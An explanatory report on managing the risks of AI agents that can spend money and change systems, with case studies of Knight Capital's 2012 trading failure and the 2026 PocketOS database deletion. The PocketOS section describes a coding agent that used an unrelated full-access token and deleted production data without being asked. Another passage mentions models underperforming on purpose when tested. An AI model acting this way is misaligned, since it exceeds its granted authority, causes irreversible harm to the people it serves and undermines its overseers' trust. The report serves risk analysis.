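# Risk Management for AI Agents with Delegated Authority: Irreversibility, Accountability and Detection Timing

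## What delegated authority is and how its risks differ from other business risks

An AI agent is a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it) running inside a software loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a web browser or a payment system, observes the result and repeats. Organisations now let agents spend money, change computer systems and send messages without a person approving each step. By the time anyone sees a mistake, the money may be gone or a customer may have received the message. Risk management for AI agents means deciding which powers to hand over and within what limits, and making sure that people find out about a mistake in time to stop it.

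*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, uses the loop to distinguish agents from other systems. Under this definition, a model that drafts a reply and then waits for a person is not an agent, however capable it is. The loop lets the system try another route when one fails. It also means that nobody has written down the system's exact steps in advance.

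### An agent that pays invoices

A hypothetical company's accounts office receives thousands of supplier invoices a month. The finance director sets up an agent that compares each invoice with the purchase order and, if they match, instructs the bank to pay. The company is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The agent holds delegated authority, which is the power to take actions that have effect for someone else. The principal grants this power in advance and does not approve each action. In this example, the finance director decided once to allow a whole class of payments, so the agent can move the company's money without anyone in the office deciding on the particular payment.

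Suppose the workload grows and the company divides it among several agents. One agent, the orchestrator, splits the task and assigns the parts to sub-agents. One reads invoices, another checks purchase orders and a third sends instructions to the bank. The delegation chain is the sequence of handovers from the company through the orchestrator to the sub-agent that pays. A condition can be lost at any handover. For example, "pay approved suppliers only" may reach the last sub-agent as "pay these". Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as splitting up a task, and so raises the question of who answers for the outcome.

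"Agent" means something different in law than in software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American common law, which requires an agent to be a person or an organisation with legal capacity. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency, and remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. An AI orchestrator may routinely create sub-agents, but it cannot bear that responsibility.

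### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility, accountability and liability are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Responsibility is the duty to do a task. Accountability means having to explain and answer for the result, and liability means having to pay or face a legal penalty. If a human clerk pays the wrong supplier, the clerk was responsible for checking the payment, the finance director may be accountable to the board, and the company may be liable to the supplier it should have paid.

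When an agent replaces a clerk, it takes over the task but not the accountability for it, and if nobody has considered who should be accountable, nobody may be. An agent can generate an explanation of a payment, but no board can discipline it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes accountability as a relation to a forum that can question an actor, judge the conduct and require a correction. A log can serve as evidence before such a forum but cannot replace it. The paper examines which safeguards a reader could identify in 63 public papers, product documents and governance texts about agents. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37 of them, the placement of checkpoints in 6, a means of recovery in 2, and a way for affected people to challenge an action in 1. These documents therefore cover monitoring far more often than correction. However, the sample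 was not random and companies may have controls that they do not publish, so the figures describe only what developers and researchers write about.

### How firms ordinarily manage risk

Conventional risk management starts by estimating how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A named person, the risk owner, is then responsible for using controls to keep the risk within a limit the firm accepts. Preventive controls stop the harm from happening; for the invoice agent, these might be a cap on each payment and a fixed list of approved suppliers. Detective controls reveal the harm, for example through a comparison of the day's payments with the day's orders. Corrective controls limit or repair the damage, for example by recalling a payment or asking the supplier for a refund. This approach still applies when the actor is an agent. Reid and colleagues use nearly the same scheme, but group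 detection and repair together as recovery, and they want an identifiable party to be responsible for each agent's actions and for the limits on it.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, put the estimate into a formula. The two economists, who work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in their own names, adapt the calculation that banks use for loan losses:

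expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Reach is the number of accounts, records or systems that the action can affect. Severity depends on how much of the damage the firm can undo, which requires someone to notice the problem in time and have a remedy. Suppose the firm has an 80% chance of detecting a wrong $10,000 payment in time, and a 50% chance of then recovering the money. Recoverability is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the expected loss is $6,000.

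Multiplying averages in this way understates the risk when one cause moves all the factors together. For example, an attacker who deceives the agent makes a harmful payment more likely, and may also hide the traces and gain access to further accounts. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the expected loss per customer session was $1,775, while multiplying the separate averages gave only $838. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the direction of the gap matters more than its size.

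### Comparison with four familiar risks

The table compares the invoice agent with risks that a firm already knows how to handle. The entries describe typical cases.

| Risk | Who acts | How fast | What deters or corrects | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee error or fraud | A person with the access of one job | Minutes to days | Pay, training, dismissal, prosecution | A manager, or a colleague who must countersign |
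| IT failure | A program following fixed instructions | Fractions of a second | Nothing deters it; engineers repair the code | Engineers, or an automatic cut-off |
| Wrong model output that a person reads | The reader | At the reader's pace | The reader's judgement and professional duty | The reader, by not acting on it |
| Outsourcing | A supplier's staff and systems | Hours to weeks | Contract terms, lost business, lawsuits | The supplier; the client by suspending work or access |
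| AI agent with delegated authority | Software that chooses its own steps | Seconds | Nothing deters it; people change its instructions, tools or model | Whoever can cut its access, if they notice in time |

The closest comparison to an AI agent is a clerk, who also holds delegated authority, makes mistakes and occasionally steals. Firms manage clerks with incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but Kolt doubts that these transfer well to AI agents. Incentives work on self-interest, which an agent arguably lacks, and building some in would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to control. Incentives also address motive, whereas an agent often fails through lack of competence, for instance when a customer-service agent meets a situation outside its training and gives the wrong policy. A fraud examiner could fairly object that honest incompetence is common among people as well.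 Nor can a firm assume that incompetence is the only risk, since Tomašev and colleagues note that frontier models in controlled tests have underperformed on purpose and behaved differently when they detected an evaluation.

Firms also restrain clerks by having one person request a payment and another approve it. According to a commentary in Solicitors Journal, an agent with a user's access and several tools can acquire the practical power to propose, approve and perform the same transaction. That is a serious weakness, but it comes from how a firm assigns credentials. Reid and colleagues count separation of duties among the practices that organisations can simply extend from people to agents.

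An IT failure resembles an agent's failure in other respects. A faulty payment program also acts faster than its supervisors, and the threat of dismissal does not improve it. Its faults are usually easier to reproduce, however, because the program follows its code, while an agent writes each request anew. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* how this can lead to double payments. When a bank's confirmation gets lost, conventional software resends the same request with the same identifying key, and the bank's system discards the duplicate. An agent may word the second request differently, so if software derives the key from the request, the two keys may not match. Wang and colleagues cite LIMBO, a 2026 benchmark in which frontier models duplicated a pending or redelivered instruction in 56% to 74% of episodes. Putting a key on every instruction lowered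 the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, so keys still work if engineers apply them outside the model.

A wrong model output, such as a bad credit score, causes harm when someone relies on it. Nagaraj and Lee note that there is usually time to review a mistaken estimate and reverse course before it leads to a loss. An agent's error is itself an action, so there is no such buffer unless the firm builds one. Nagaraj and Lee therefore measure the consequences of an action rather than the accuracy of an estimate, which is what a bank would normally measure.

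A firm that outsources work already lets outsiders act in its name and out of its sight. But a payroll company has assets, a reputation and a manager the firm can call, and an AI agent has none of these. The firm can check the agent's vendor and sign a contract with it, as with any supplier, but that contract does not bind the agent. The vendor may also have supplied only the model, while the firm chose the tools, instructions and bank access, so both may have contributed to a wrong payment.

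Much of this is familiar risk in a stronger form. Reid and colleagues class machine speed, identical flaws across many copies and the absence of deterrents as new. They are new compared with a human workforce, but ordinary software has had them for decades. Agents are new in combining that speed with the discretion that firms used to reserve for people. A conventional payment program cannot be fooled by a persuasive sentence in the text of an invoice, because it takes no instructions from that text. A clerk can be fooled, but pays slowly enough for a colleague to ask questions. An agent can be fooled and act on the sentence hundreds of times in a morning. It may also create further agents and pass its authority on to them, which has no close precedent among clerks or payment programs.

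### The exposure window

The speed of an agent matters only in relation to the speed of the people and systems that can stop it. The exposure window, W, is the time from a first wrong action until the agent stops:

W = detection time + decision time + shutdown time

Detection lasts until a person notices a problem or a monitoring program flags it. Decision time covers working out what to do and finding a person with the authority to do it. Shutdown lasts until the final action ends, which can be later than it appears because, as Reid and colleagues warn, sub-agents may keep running after their orchestrator has stopped. If the agent takes r actions per second, about r × W actions follow the first error, where W is the total time in seconds across the three stages.

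If the invoice agent makes one payment every two seconds (r = 0.5) and the office needs ten minutes, or 600 seconds, to stop it, about 300 payments will follow the first wrong one.

Whether those 300 payments do any harm depends on how they are connected to the first. If the agent misread one digit on one invoice, and each later payment has a separate 1% chance of error, the office should expect about three more wrong payments. If the agent instead misaligned two columns of the supplier file and matched every supplier with the bank account on the next line, all 300 are wrong. At an average of $2,000 a payment, the wrong payments total about $8,000 in the first case and about $600,000 in the second, even though the agent and the window are the same and each case starts with one reading error.

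Detection, decision and shutdown deserve separate attention. If they take eight minutes, ninety seconds and thirty seconds of the ten-minute window, an instant off switch would prevent only 15 payments, while halving the detection time would prevent 120.

Research gives little reason to expect agents to shorten detection time by catching their own errors. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, the agent still completed the task in 30.5% of runs and never detected the error in 38.5%. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop applications, found that even the strongest models noticed their own errors unprompted in at most 37.7% of cases. Checking the final result can miss errors too. In one run Rahman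 and colleagues describe, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark scored the task as solved.

Wang and colleagues studied where the delay arises in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The fault typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared after another two-thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record already held evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. The study covers only failed runs, so it leaves out errors that an agent caught and repaired, and a language model annotated the runs. Even so, it suggests that an independent check on the evidence already in the record could shorten W considerably.

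Even quick review prevents harm only if it ends before the point of no return, the moment after which nobody can undo an action. Tomašev and colleagues give a financial trade, a deleted database and an external email as examples of irreversible tasks, and a draft email as a reversible one. Shi and DiFranzo observe that a checkpoint that appears after a payment "records consent too late".

A firm can sometimes delay the point at which an action becomes irreversible. Suppose the bank holds each of the agent's payments for four minutes, during which the office can cancel it. If the office stops the agent after ten minutes, about 180 payments from the first six minutes have already gone through, but it can cancel the last 120. With a hold longer than ten minutes, it could cancel them all. Nagaraj and Lee's proof that no amount of detection can bring irreversible harm within an acceptable limit,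 so that only prevention works, assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. That assumption is reasonable for an instant transfer with no hold but false for a payment that waits until a check has finished, although one could fairly call the wait itself a preventive control.

### How errors accumulate over many steps

The exposure window begins with a first error, so a firm also needs some idea of how soon to expect one. If each step has a probability p of going wrong, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

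1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that every step goes right. Wang and colleagues calculate that with an error rate of 1% per step, this chance falls below one half at 69 steps. At 0.1% per step, a run of 300 steps still has about a 26% chance of containing an error. Doubling the number of steps can at most double the probability of an error, and it does less than that as the probability nears 100%. Nagaraj and Lee use the same formula but wrongly write that doubling the steps more than doubles the probability.

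Independence means that an error at one step does not change the probability of an error at the next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of how long models can carry out a task correctly, also assumes a constant error rate and no self-correction in its version of the calculation. It then reports that real models' error rates are not constant. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) likewise offers a constant failure rate as a baseline against which to measure deviations.

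The departures from independent errors are large and at first seem contradictory. Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong, which seems to make long tasks more likely to fail. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks and found that success on the longest chains was 33 percentage points higher than independent errors would predict. Part of that gap may come from the test's design, since agents could sometimes finish a chain without performing every nominal subtask.

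Both results are possible if errors cluster. If an agent does 100 runs of 20 steps each, with an average error rate of 5% per step and independent errors, about 36 runs have no errors and most of the rest have one or two. If 10 of the runs instead go wrong at half their steps and the other 90 at none, the average is still 5%, but each bad run has about ten errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independence as "a useful null model" and describes a similar pattern, in which outcomes tend to be either fine or catastrophic, with a trigger that researchers cannot yet reliably predict. An accounts office that tracks only the average error rate could not tell whether to expect scattered wrong payments or a single run like the one with the misaligned columns.

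## Knight Capital in 2012: an automated trader that people could not stop in time

On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of trading that nobody at the firm had intended. The software followed fixed instructions and contained no language model, so any feature of this failure that reappears with AI agents is not new. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) is the fullest public account. Knight agreed to this settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

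### How an abandoned function came back into use

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. A Knight router named SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The SEC calls the original orders parent orders and the smaller ones child orders. A parent order to buy 10,000 shares might become 50 child orders for 200 shares each, and the router has to stop once the purchases add up to 10,000.

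The router had an old function, Power Peg, that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this count to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would no longer stop when the parent order was complete, but this did no harm as long as nothing activated it.

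In July 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. The code was meant to replace the router's Power Peg function and reused its flag, a setting on an order that determines which function the router runs. Starting on July 27, Knight copied the new code onto the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

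When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on August 1, the seven servers handled the orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for each parent order, no matter how many shares had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. While processing 212 customer orders, the router obtained more than 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. The SEC (2013) press release gives 4 million as the number of orders, but the settlement uses that figure for executions and gives the number of orders only as "millions".

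Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. Most of the loss seems to have come from getting out of these positions. Knight's own buying had pushed prices up, and it then had to sell at lower ones, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). The $440 million in that headline was an early figure that people still repeat. Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, from later that year, gives $457.6 million, and the SEC's final figure is "over $460 million".

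### Forty-five minutes

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight employees 97 automated emails about an error affecting a separate set of orders for early trading. The emails named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the whole event. This is easier to say in hindsight, but an error message about a function that Knight believed it had just deleted was strange, and staff had 89 minutes before the open to ask about it.

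The exposure window, here from the first wrong order until the router stopped, lasted about 45 minutes. Four million executions took place in that time, an average of about 1,480 a second, and the eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

At the opening, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in an internal account, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from because the account collected them from several sources. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and did not show the account's limit, so staff had to know it already. The screen also fell behind and showed inaccurate figures during heavy trading. The SEC does not give separate times for detection, decision and shutdown, but most of the 45 minutes seems to have been decision time, as the technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

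Staff could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause. But Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so, and disconnecting a system that carried about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares would have been a serious step for an engineer to take alone.

Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. That code was working correctly, and without it, new orders carrying the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too. Undoing the latest change is a sensible response to many software faults, but here it increased the rate of harm while staff were trying to shorten its duration. The simple estimate of harm as rate multiplied by time assumes a steady rate, so it does not account for this increase.

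An automatic limit could have blocked the orders much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account accumulating the positions, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion and grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that pace, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. Even if trading had started a hundred times more slowly, that would have taken only about 80 seconds. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. At the same rate, the loss on $2 million would have been $140,000.

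### Why most of the trades stood

An exchange can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" only if its price is far from a reference price. After the flash crash of May 6, 2010, which briefly erased about $1 trillion of share value, exchanges agreed with the SEC to give their officials less discretion over cancellations. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change Amending Rule 128* (2010) contains the New York exchange's version. When an event affects twenty or more stocks within five minutes, the exchange cancels only trades priced at least 30% away from the reference price. Officials may use a lower threshold if the exchange's own systems malfunction, but not if a user's systems do.

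The exchange reviewed 148 stocks and cancelled trades in six, at prices 30% or more from that day's opening price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). One was Wizzard Software, a tiny company whose shares rose to $14.76 from $3.50 the day before, as City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reported. The exchange cancelled Wizzard trades at $4.68 or more, according to the cut-offs listed in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*, which implies an opening price of $3.60. Anyone who had sold at $14 therefore lost the sale, but a sale at $4.60, 28% above the opening price, stood.

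Prices in most stocks never moved that far. The SEC counted 75 stocks in which Knight accounted for more than a fifth of trading and contributed to a price move of more than 5%. In 37 of these, the price moved by more than 10%. Most of the trades looked ordinary individually, and the damage came from their number, which a test of each trade's price does not measure.

Cancelling more trades would have moved the loss to other people, some of whom had already acted assuming their sales were final. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes, Financial Planning reported. Knight's trades were therefore compensable, meaning that the firm could not undo them but could offset them with later trades. It sold what it had bought and bought back what it had sold, which cost more than $460 million.

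Knight Capital's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). On August 6, investors put in $400 million in exchange for stock convertible into about 267 million shares. Knight Capital Group (2012) wrote in its notice of the rescue that customers and trading partners had lost confidence and that the resulting liquidity crisis had threatened its ability to continue. Knight merged with a rival, Getco, the following year.

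### Limits that do not wait for a person

The main legal remedy, the SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), already existed before Knight's failure in 2012. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010 and its requirements took effect during 2011, although *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), a paper on AI trading agents, describes it as a response to failures that included Knight's. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, and paid $12 million.

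The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls that reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that exceed price or size limits, either individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker itself must control these financial checks, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. The checks happen before an order reaches the market, so they work even if nobody is watching.

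The SEC found that Knight lacked such checks where it needed them. The firm did not compare the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it, which would have shown that 212 had entered and millions had left. It had no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders. It did limit order prices to within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but that limit did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, as the 212 had. Even if it had covered them, it would have limited only the price of each order, and the fault was in the quantity. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since some strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down when they reached a limit based on profit and loss.

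Knight's compliance staff had nevertheless concluded that the firm met the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk had lost nearly $7.5 million after mistakenly using test data to generate live price quotes. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether others could also send erroneous orders. A firm can also appear to meet the rule while setting its limits too loosely. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, still finds firms with unreasonable capital and credit thresholds.

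Under the 2010 circuit breaker rules, an exchange could pause trading in a stock if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. CMS's *SEC* (2012) quotes Schapiro crediting these pauses with limiting the event's impact. They protected other investors more than they protected Knight, though, because a breaker responds to a stock's price and does not stop a firm from trading heavily in stocks whose prices move less. As first written, the rules also allowed pauses only from 9:45 a.m., 15 minutes after the opening.

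After Knight, exchanges began to add kill switches, which cut off a firm whose orders have gone wrong. Flanagan (2012), in *Exchanges Bank on 'Kill Switches' to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*, described the idea as a main outcome of an SEC meeting with the industry that October. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of experimental trading agents built on language models, notes that EU rules now require algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. A kill switch that a person has to press shortens only the last part of the exposure window, after that person has decided to use it.

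### How far these limits carry over to AI agents

Knight's failure already involved speed and finality, two of the main worries about AI agents. The router was far faster than a language model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that one agent, TradingAgents, took over four minutes per decision, so it could have made at most eleven decisions in Knight's 45 minutes. Such an agent becomes fast when it passes its decisions to conventional trading software or when many copies run at once.

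The bigger difference is the range of possible actions. Knight's router could only send orders to buy or sell shares, and every order had a quantity and a price. Another program could therefore add up the orders in dollars and compare the total with a limit, regardless of why the router had sent them. All the orders also left through Knight's connections to the market, so a check there could cover every one.

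An AI agent that only trades or pays can work under the same kind of limit. In May 2026 Robinhood (2026), an American broker for small investors, opened its platform to customers' own AI agents. An agent can trade only with the money the customer puts in a separate account, and can spend only up to a set amount on its own virtual card. Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time. If the agent only buys shares with the money in the account, a customer who puts in $500 can lose at most $500, even if they don't stop the agent in time. *Type-Checked Compliance* proposes a stricter version for financial firms, in which software must prove mathematically that each order respects the limits before the order is sent.

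Such limits need to be outside the model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that trading agents in the research literature consider risk but rarely enforce limits on it. The descriptions of two of them, FinMem and Alpha-GPT 2.0, include cautious modes but no automatic stop. According to the study, an attacker may also tamper with the inputs to a limit. For example, if the permitted size of a trade depends on how risky the agent judges the market to be, a false news report could loosen the limit. A false report could not loosen a fixed dollar cap in this way.

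Stopping an agent can also cause harm. The same study recommends that when many agents trade the same stock, an agent that breaches a limit should halt and keep its position, since automatic selling by all of them could drive the price down further. Exchanges can pause trading for everyone, but some other marketplaces have no such circuit breakers. IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (2025) gives the example of retailers whose agents all rush to order a year's stock from the same suppliers. The existing breakers may not be enough even in finance. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said in *Agents of change* (2026) that the bank was exploring whether markets need similar safeguards against faulty AI models, and that a human check on every agent action was unlikely to be realistic.

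Numerical limits work much less well for an agent that can send emails, change databases and use a browser. A firm can cap how many emails the agent sends an hour or how many records it changes, much as trading firms limit the rate of their messages to an exchange. Such caps would contain a failure like Knight's, where the damage came from many small executions averaging about a hundred shares each. They do little when a single action causes all the damage, such as an email that sends a client's file to the wrong person or a command that deletes a whole database. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, notes that a single malicious instruction planted in what an office agent reads can set off mass messages, data deletion or misuse of passwords and keys.

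In principle, a firm could assign a dollar amount to every action and cap the total. A share order already includes that amount, but for an email it depends on what the email says and who receives it. Somebody would have to judge each email before it was sent, which is the work the firm delegated to the agent. General tools also give an agent several ways to reach the same result. If a firm limits deletions in its database tool but lets the agent write and run programs, the agent may be able to delete the same records with a program. A broker's check works because every order has to pass through it, and a firm would have to route its agents' actions through a similar check.

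The practice of blocking an action before it happens, without relying on anyone to notice it, does carry over to AI agents. For actions that a firm cannot usefully price or count, that usually means withholding access. According to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA has suggested that brokers may need new kinds of oversight, including tracking what agents do and restricting the systems agents can reach. An agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it, however fast it acts, but it also cannot do legitimate work that requires that permission.

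## PocketOS in 2026: a company database deleted in nine seconds

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental businesses. The database held the live data those businesses depended on. The agent was supposed to be working in staging, a separate copy of the system where developers test changes, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. PocketOS got its data back about two days later because its hosting company, Railway, still had a copy that PocketOS could not reach on its own.

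### From a staging task to a deleted volume

The company's founder, Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During its staging task, it ran into a credential mismatch, where a login detail was not the one the system expected. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk on which a service keeps its data.

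To do so it needed a token, which works like a password for Railway's API (the interface programs use to send Railway commands). The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent sent one request containing the command volumeDelete, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

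Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system continued to bill them.

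When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This "confession" got a lot of attention, but it is weak evidence about the cause because the model generated it afterwards in reply to an accusing question. The rule it quoted is more informative. It prohibited destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user had requested them. Read literally, the rule did not cover a request to a hosting company. Crane concluded that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that tokens and APIs have to enforce the limits.

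### Where the accounts differ

Crane's post and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, both date the deletion to Friday, April 24. In ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) implies it happened on Saturday by calling Sunday "the day after the initial incident". Leib probably confused the deletion with the post about it. Leib also dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces an announcement dated Monday, April 27. Time zones could explain that difference.

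Crane gave 30 hours as the time between the deletion and his post, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps in the data. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* instead describes a 30-hour outage.

The disagreement about backups matters more. Crane wrote that the agent had deleted them all. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer, and that Railway also keeps offsite disaster backups whether or not a customer has set up their own. He does not specify which copy Railway used. Railway's public instructions are less reassuring. Its *Backups* page warns that wiping a volume deletes all its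 backups, and *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, its guide for users of a common database program, says that only a copy they export and store elsewhere will survive the deletion of a volume.

Crane complained that every Railway token effectively gives full control. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that work only in one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. These claims are compatible because the narrower tokens limit where someone can act, while Crane wanted a limit on what they can do there. A token created to manage domains and restricted to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

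Both sides agree that once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane, the company restored the data within 30 minutes. Yet Crane wrote that he had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quoted a reply from Cooper. Most of the two days therefore seems to have been spent getting the problem to someone who could solve it.

### The same deletion with and without an undo

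Whether PocketOS could undo the deletion depended on how the command reached Railway. When a customer deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing the data and emailed a link to restore it. Railway erased the data immediately if the request came through the API, as the agent's did. Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes, so the dashboard's delay would have left him more than 47 hours to cancel the deletion.

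Railway knew about this difference. Eleven days earlier, another customer had reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had deleted the wrong one of two volumes with the same API command, and asked whether Railway had any snapshot of the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour period applied only to the dashboard, but did not mention disaster backups. If Railway keeps these for everyone, it may have had this customer's data too, although there could have been a technical obstacle not mentioned in the thread. The thread closed automatically after that one reply, while Crane's post had 6.8 million views.

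A firm cannot rely on a recovery that depends on getting the chief executive's attention. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) call an action restorable only if somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the principal can already restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. PocketOS met only the first condition. Railway had the data, but PocketOS could not restore it alone, and people had already turned up for cars when the rental businesses had no record of their reservations. Under this scheme the deletion was "hard to recover", one level below irreversible.

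Within days, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that volume deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays the deletion of backups as well. These delays would have prevented the PocketOS outage, or at least shortened it to the time needed to notice and cancel the deletion.

Delayed deletion has limits, though. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the 48 hours end on Sunday evening, before a Monday-to-Friday office reopens. The delay also covers only the operations to which Railway has applied it. In May 2026, a customer who had replaced a volume learned that deleted volumes have a grace period but wiped ones apparently do not (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). In a support thread titled *Volume data loss*, a customer's tables were empty but the volume was intact, so there was no deletion to cancel. According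 to Railway's automated reply, it had no automatic snapshots from which to restore the data.

### Snapshots, delays, staged changes and compensation

A snapshot is a copy of the data at one moment. Railway keeps daily snapshots for six days, and restoring the latest one loses any changes made since, which can be almost 24 hours of work. Point-in-time recovery reduces that loss by also logging every change, so the database program can start from an older copy and replay the log up to the minute before the mistake. Railway's guide advises customers to practise a restore and record how long it took and how old the copy was. PocketOS discovered during the emergency that its copy was three months old.

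Staging changes can prevent a mistaken deletion before it starts. Railway's dashboard can collect proposed changes and show what would be different, and nothing takes effect until the customer presses a button to deploy them. A customer who discards a staged deletion loses no data. This protection depends on somebody reading the list before pressing the button, whereas a delayed deletion still helps a firm that approved the change by mistake.

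None of these methods can retrieve a payment or an email that has already left the firm. The usual approach for such actions is a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets the old one. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem built a method on this idea for long database jobs that would otherwise have blocked other users for hours. Their method, which they called a saga, divides a job into short transactions T1, T2, T3 and so on, and gives each a compensating transaction C1, C2, C3. If T4 fails, the system runs C3, C2 and C1 in that order. The compensation only has to return the system to an acceptable state, which may differ from the earlier one.

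Suppose a shop's agent creates an order, charges the customer's card, emails a confirmation and then has the goods shipped.

| Step | Remedy | Kind | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the order | Delete the record | Restorable, as long as nobody outside the shop has seen or acted on it | Perhaps a gap in the order numbers |
| Charge the card | Refund the payment | Compensable | Two entries on the customer's statement, and possibly a fee for the shop |
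| Email the customer | Send a correction | Compensable if the email had a wrong delivery date; irreversible if it disclosed another customer's address | The first email, which the customer may have read |
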